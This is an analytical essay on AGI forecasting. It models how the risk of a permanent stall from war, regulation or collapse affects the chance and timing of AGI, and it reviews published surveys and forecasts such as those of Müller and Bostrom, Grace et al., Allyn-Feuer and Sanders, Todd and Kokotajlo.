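By December 2026, the case that a slowdown was feasible had become much stronger than a year earlier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. The US and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline is far short of an agreement to stop, but the two countries could build on it, and chipmaking is concentrated enough for them to enforce a deal.

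There are stronger reasons to doubt that a lasting halt will happen. The companies asking for limits are still racing, and Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest Gemini model a day before Amodei's November essay. The US administration opposes even modest rules. Everyone who agreed to a halt would also be tempted to abandon it, and the temptation would grow each year as AGI got cheaper to build.

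Waiting periods, limits on research compute and a temporary US pause can delay AGI by anywhere from a few weeks to several years. A US–China agreement supported by other chipmaking countries could plausibly delay it for decades. Only a worldwide ban that covered both chips and methods, and that no later government ever abandoned, could prevent AGI by itself. Nobody has a workable plan for making such a ban permanent. A delay could also prevent AGI indirectly if a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war followed by a permanent collapse, happened before research resumed.

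## How the risk of a stall changes the probability and timing of AGI

A stall prevents AGI only if it comes first and people never recover from it. The chance of that depends on how likely AGI and a stall each are in a given year, and on how likely people are to recover. Nobody knows these probabilities, so the examples below use illustrative values to help show which disagreements change the answer.

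### Which comes first

The hazard rate of an event is the probability per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If AGI has a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance that it arrives this year is 10%. The chance that it arrives next year is 9%, because there is a 10% chance that it will already be here.

Suppose AGI has a constant hazard rate of h and a permanent stall has one of s. Whenever one of them finally happens, the odds are h to s that it is AGI, so

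chance that AGI comes first = h / (h + s)

If the annual chance of AGI (h) is 10% and the annual chance of a stall (s) is 1%, AGI comes first with a probability of 91%. If h is 2% and s is still 1%, the probability is 67%. It is lower because, without stalls, AGI would take 50 years on average instead of ten, which leaves much more time for a stall to happen first.

The stall risk also changes when AGI is likely to arrive. With h at 10% a year and no stalls, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 6.9 years, and a stall risk of 1% a year raises that to 7.3. With h at 2%, the same risk raises it from 35 years to 46. But in the futures where AGI does arrive, the stall risk shortens the average wait, from 50 years to 33 with h at 2%, because stalls mostly prevent late arrivals. Someone can therefore consistently think that AGI will come fairly soon or not at all.

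Many stalls would end. Let q be the chance that people recover from one and resume research with the same prospects as before. If P is the chance that AGI ever arrives, then

P = h/(h + s) + s/(h + s) × q × P

The first term covers the futures where AGI comes before any stall. The second covers those where a stall comes first but people recover, and then have the same chance P as at the start. Solving for P gives

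P = h / (h + s(1 − q))

With h at 2%, s at 1% and q at 0.9, P is about 95%, compared with 67% if no stall ever ended. Even so, a stall comes first in a third of these futures, and one that lasts 300 years delays AGI by at least 300 years.

An estimate of 1% a year is probably too high for the risk of a permanent stall. The experts' 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.3% a year, and research would probably resume after most such catastrophes. The 1% estimate may be too low if we include temporary stalls, such as those caused by a ban or a collapse in funding.

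### When the chance of AGI fades

With a constant hazard rate and no stalls, AGI is certain to arrive eventually. But the hazard rate could fall, for example because research slows down. Suppose it starts at 20% a year and shrinks by 10% a year. Over all future time, the yearly hazards then add up to 20%/10% = 2, and the chance that AGI ever arrives is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

In the other 14% of futures, research continues forever, but each year it is less likely to succeed. These futures need not involve a war, a ban or a collapse.

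| Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance that it ever will, if it hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 86% |
| 5 | 54% | 70% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 20 | 82% | 24% |

A permanent-stall risk of 1% a year lowers the 86% only to 82%, because most of the chance of AGI comes early.

A forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate can also fall simply because AGI hasn't arrived, even if research has not slowed. Suppose someone thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10% a year, because current methods are nearly good enough, or 0.2% a year, because something essential is missing. After ten years without AGI, they should lower the probability of the 10% rate from 50% to 27%.

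This kind of uncertainty also makes stalls more important. With a 1% stall risk, the chance that AGI comes first is 91% if the higher rate is right and 17% if the lower one is, which averages to 54%. Putting the average hazard rate of 5.1% into the formula would give 84%, which is far too high.

### Surveys that assume away a stall

Many published forecasts leave out some of these risks. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed about 550 people and got 170 replies. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2040, and a 90% chance by 2075. In a 2011 survey, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg also told people to assume that no global catastrophe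 would halt progress.

Even assuming no disruption, about one in six respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would never exist. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or "never", and 16.5% chose "never" when asked for the year by which the chance of such machines existing would reach 90%. Only 4% chose it when asked about a 50% chance.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the even-odds date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Only the first question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The paper suggests that respondents who expected such disruption could conceivably account for the gap.

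The risk of a stall is unlikely to explain the gap between the 50% dates of 2047 and 2116. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year from 2023, a 50% chance by 2047 implies about 2.9% a year. A permanent stall would have to be about as likely each year as AGI itself to move the 50% date to 2116. That is ten times the yearly risk experts give for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Stalls also can't explain why the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, because few stalls would happen so soon.

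To convert a conditional answer into an unconditional one, a forecaster has to put the possibility of disruption back in:

chance of AGI by a given year = (chance of no disruption × chance of AGI without it) + (chance of disruption × chance of AGI despite it)

The 50% chance of AGI by 2047 assumes no disruption. If there is a 10% chance of disruption, and a 20% chance of AGI by 2047 despite it, the overall probability is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%. Müller and Bostrom's 90% by 2075 covers a longer period, so the chance of disruption might be 20%. If AGI still had a 50% chance of arriving by 2075 after a disruption, the overall probability would be 82%.

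The calculation should count only disruptions that come before AGI, since later ones can't delay it. The surveys' wording also doesn't exclude every kind of stall. For example, a treaty against AGI would leave most scientific activity intact, so some respondents may already have allowed for one in their forecasts. Adjusting those forecasts for the same risk again would count it twice.

The age of these surveys matters more than the correction. Grace and colleagues' respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, about three years after the survey.

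Individual forecasters leave out stalls too. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow scenario in which AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. The essay calls this a lower bound on progress but excludes catastrophes, wars and deliberate pauses, any of which could slow progress further.

In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, "absent any slowing down". If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown that ruled this out, the overall chance would also be 25%.

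### Ten things that have to go right by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives explicit probabilities for stalls. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and lists ten conditions that must all be met for such AI to exist by 2043. Five are technical or industrial: better algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), low enough running costs (16%), good cheap robots (60%), and enough chips and power (46%). The other five each require the world to avoid a particular derailment.

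| Derailment to avoid | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, for example if an early AGI advises people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
| All five, multiplied | 38% | 72% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the first four rows gives 42% for 2043, and including the fifth row lowers that to 38%. Including the technical steps as well gives 0.4%.

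Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started their estimate for war with other people's forecasts, including one from a group of superforecasters that implied a 36% chance of conflict between China and Taiwan within 15 years. They also thought that progress towards AGI would make war more likely, because a country about to lose its economic and military standing might attack first. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

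Multiplying ten probabilities is valid only if the steps are independent or if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this danger, citing the forecaster Nate Silver, who once gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has survived five stages probably has a better than even chance of surviving the sixth. They say they avoided this mistake, and they did adjust their figures for a world on course for AGI. They show much less sign of adjusting, for example, the risk of a depression for a world that has already avoided a major war.

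The assumption that the five derailments are independent matters because disasters tend to occur together. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression and lead to emergency controls on AI. If the derailments overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 70%, and if they never overlapped, it would be 15%. But the independence assumption is not the main reason the forecast is so low. Even 70% would raise the forecast only from 0.4% to 0.7%, because the probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to just 1.1%.

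The demanding definition matters more. Legg's minimal AGI doesn't require robots, mass production or a low price, and dropping those steps leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, or 9% after allowing for derailments. The 16% probability assigned to low running costs also looks pessimistic now. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which found that AI has continued to cost only about 3% as much as people on METR's tasks, even as the tasks have become much longer. The analysis covers only tasks AI can already do, though AI couldn't do them in 2023.

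The chance of a derailment also depends on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count any delay past 2043 as a derailment, even one of two years. Their chance of avoiding all five derailments is higher for 2100 than for 2043, although disasters have 57 more years in which to happen, because a ten-year setback would no longer matter. Their overall forecast for AGI rises from 0.4% by 2043 to 41% by 2100.

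They also assume that if AGI comes by 2043, it will come near the end of that period. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. Their combined risk of 62% over 20 years is nearly 5% a year. At that rate, the world would have an 86% chance of avoiding a derailment for three years. The real risk would probably be spread less evenly over time, since some of the wars and regulations they fear would be reactions to AGI getting close.

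### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that AI would either reach a critical level by around 2030 or start to improve much more slowly. The argument has three steps:

1. AI has improved because its inputs have grown extremely fast. Training compute had grown more than fourfold a year and algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year.
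2. This growth can't continue much beyond 2030, because money, chips and skilled researchers would all run short.
3. AI is most likely to reach the critical level while its inputs are growing fastest.

The critical level in this argument is AI that can do much of AI research, because such AI could replace the missing researchers and earn enough to pay for more chips. Todd thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, but said his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

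To quantify the third step, suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that produces it. At 12-fold growth a year, developers achieve 1.08 tenfold increases a year. If compute and algorithms each improved by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, or 0.35 tenfold increases, and the hazard rate would fall to about a third of its level at 12-fold growth. If effective compute grew by only 40% a year, it would fall to about a seventh.

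The table applies these ratios. The yearly chance of AGI starts at 15%, which gives about even odds by the end of 2030, then falls to 5% in the 2030s and 2% after that. The last column adds a 1% yearly risk of a permanent stall.

| When AGI arrives | Hazard rate per year | Probability without stalls | Probability with a 1% stall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 15% | 48% | 47% |
| 2031–2040 | 5% | 21% | 19% |
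| 2041–2060 | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| 2061–2100 | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| After 2100 | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Never | – | 0% | 15% |

In this forecast, almost half of the probability of AGI falls in the next four years, but about a fifth falls after 2060 if stalls are ignored. The risk of a stall lowers the total probability of AGI by 15 percentage points. Nearly all of that reduction falls in the later years, so the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving moves only from 2031 to 2032.

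If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2031 to 2049 in the forecast without stalls. When the risk of a stall is included, the chance that AGI ever arrives falls from 85% to 75%, even if no stall has happened yet. Anyone who accepts Todd's argument now should therefore not just move the forecast back five years if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

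The size of the change should also depend on why AGI hasn't arrived. Wiblin, who likewise expects slower progress after 2030 unless AI developers unlock something new, lists four open questions:

- how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether current models lack some crucial ability, such as original insight
- how much training on checkable tasks improves other work
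- whether a shortage of compute would limit research even if AI did all of it

If AI in 2031 can do nearly everything a researcher does but lacks chips for experiments, a hazard rate of 10% for AGI might still be reasonable, because factories will keep making chips. If AI still can't run a shop at a profit, even 2% might be too high.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between the hazard rate and the growth of inputs. If AGI depends on an idea that needs little compute, the number of people looking for it may matter more than how fast that number is rising. Even if the field had almost stopped growing by 2035, more people could be working on AI then than in 2026, so the hazard rate might not fall at all.

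In October 2026, Todd wrote that the techniques behind recent progress had all kept working, but that most of his forecasts had been too low. For example, in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Faster progress makes AGI more likely to arrive before the inputs run short, though it doesn't make them last longer.

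### Four scenarios for 2030 and the newest forecasts

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities.

| Progress after 2025 | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
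| Slows | The work of a useful assistant, but without a robust ability to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month, with some learning on the job | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above the human level, in pursuit of broad goals | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

By December 2026, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take people a working week, so even if progress stopped today, AI in 2030 would be more capable at software work than the first scenario describes. Progress has also been faster than the trend Bengio and colleagues used, which implied that AI would complete tasks of several hours with 80% reliability by 2027. According to Todd, AI reached three hours in April 2026. The ability to keep learning, which separates the second scenario from the third,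 has improved much less clearly.

For the fourth scenario, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study of whether AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. That would be a threefold acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about twofold at Anthropic.

Several well-known forecasters now expect something like the fourth scenario, some of them before 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. His opponent in the debate, Ege Erdil, puts that chance at about 20%. Erdil co-wrote the essay that describes AI able to replace human workers as inevitable, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

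Kanchwala reported in 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, or by about 2029. Legg gives at least even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had moved from 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

The figures in this table assume a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance that the event happens by the date given. The last two columns show the chance that the event happens before a permanent stall, for two levels of stall risk.

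| Forecaster | Event | Even odds by about | Stall risk of 1% a year | Stall risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | 2028 | 97% | 95% |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 97% | 95% |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2029 | 96% | 92% |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 2030 | 95% | 90% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | 83% | 71% |
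| LEAP panel, 2026 | AI better than most experts at non-physical work | 2050 | 74% | 59% |

The dates are not directly comparable. Kokotajlo's event is much more demanding than Legg's, so the two disagree more than the table suggests. Erdil's full automation probably requires capable robots as well as AGI.

Legg and Hassabis also have a commercial interest in AI, but Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If AGI likewise took one to three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis expects, it would arrive between late 2028 and 2035.

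Forecasts can also affect what happens. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the world needs a serious plan for AI and should improve relations with China in case a global treaty is needed. If their warnings led to a treaty that slowed AI research, AGI could arrive later than Kokotajlo predicted because governments had believed his forecast.

Doubling the stall risk from 1% to 2% a year lowers the 2028 forecasts by less than three percentage points, but lowers the LEAP panel's forecast by about 15.
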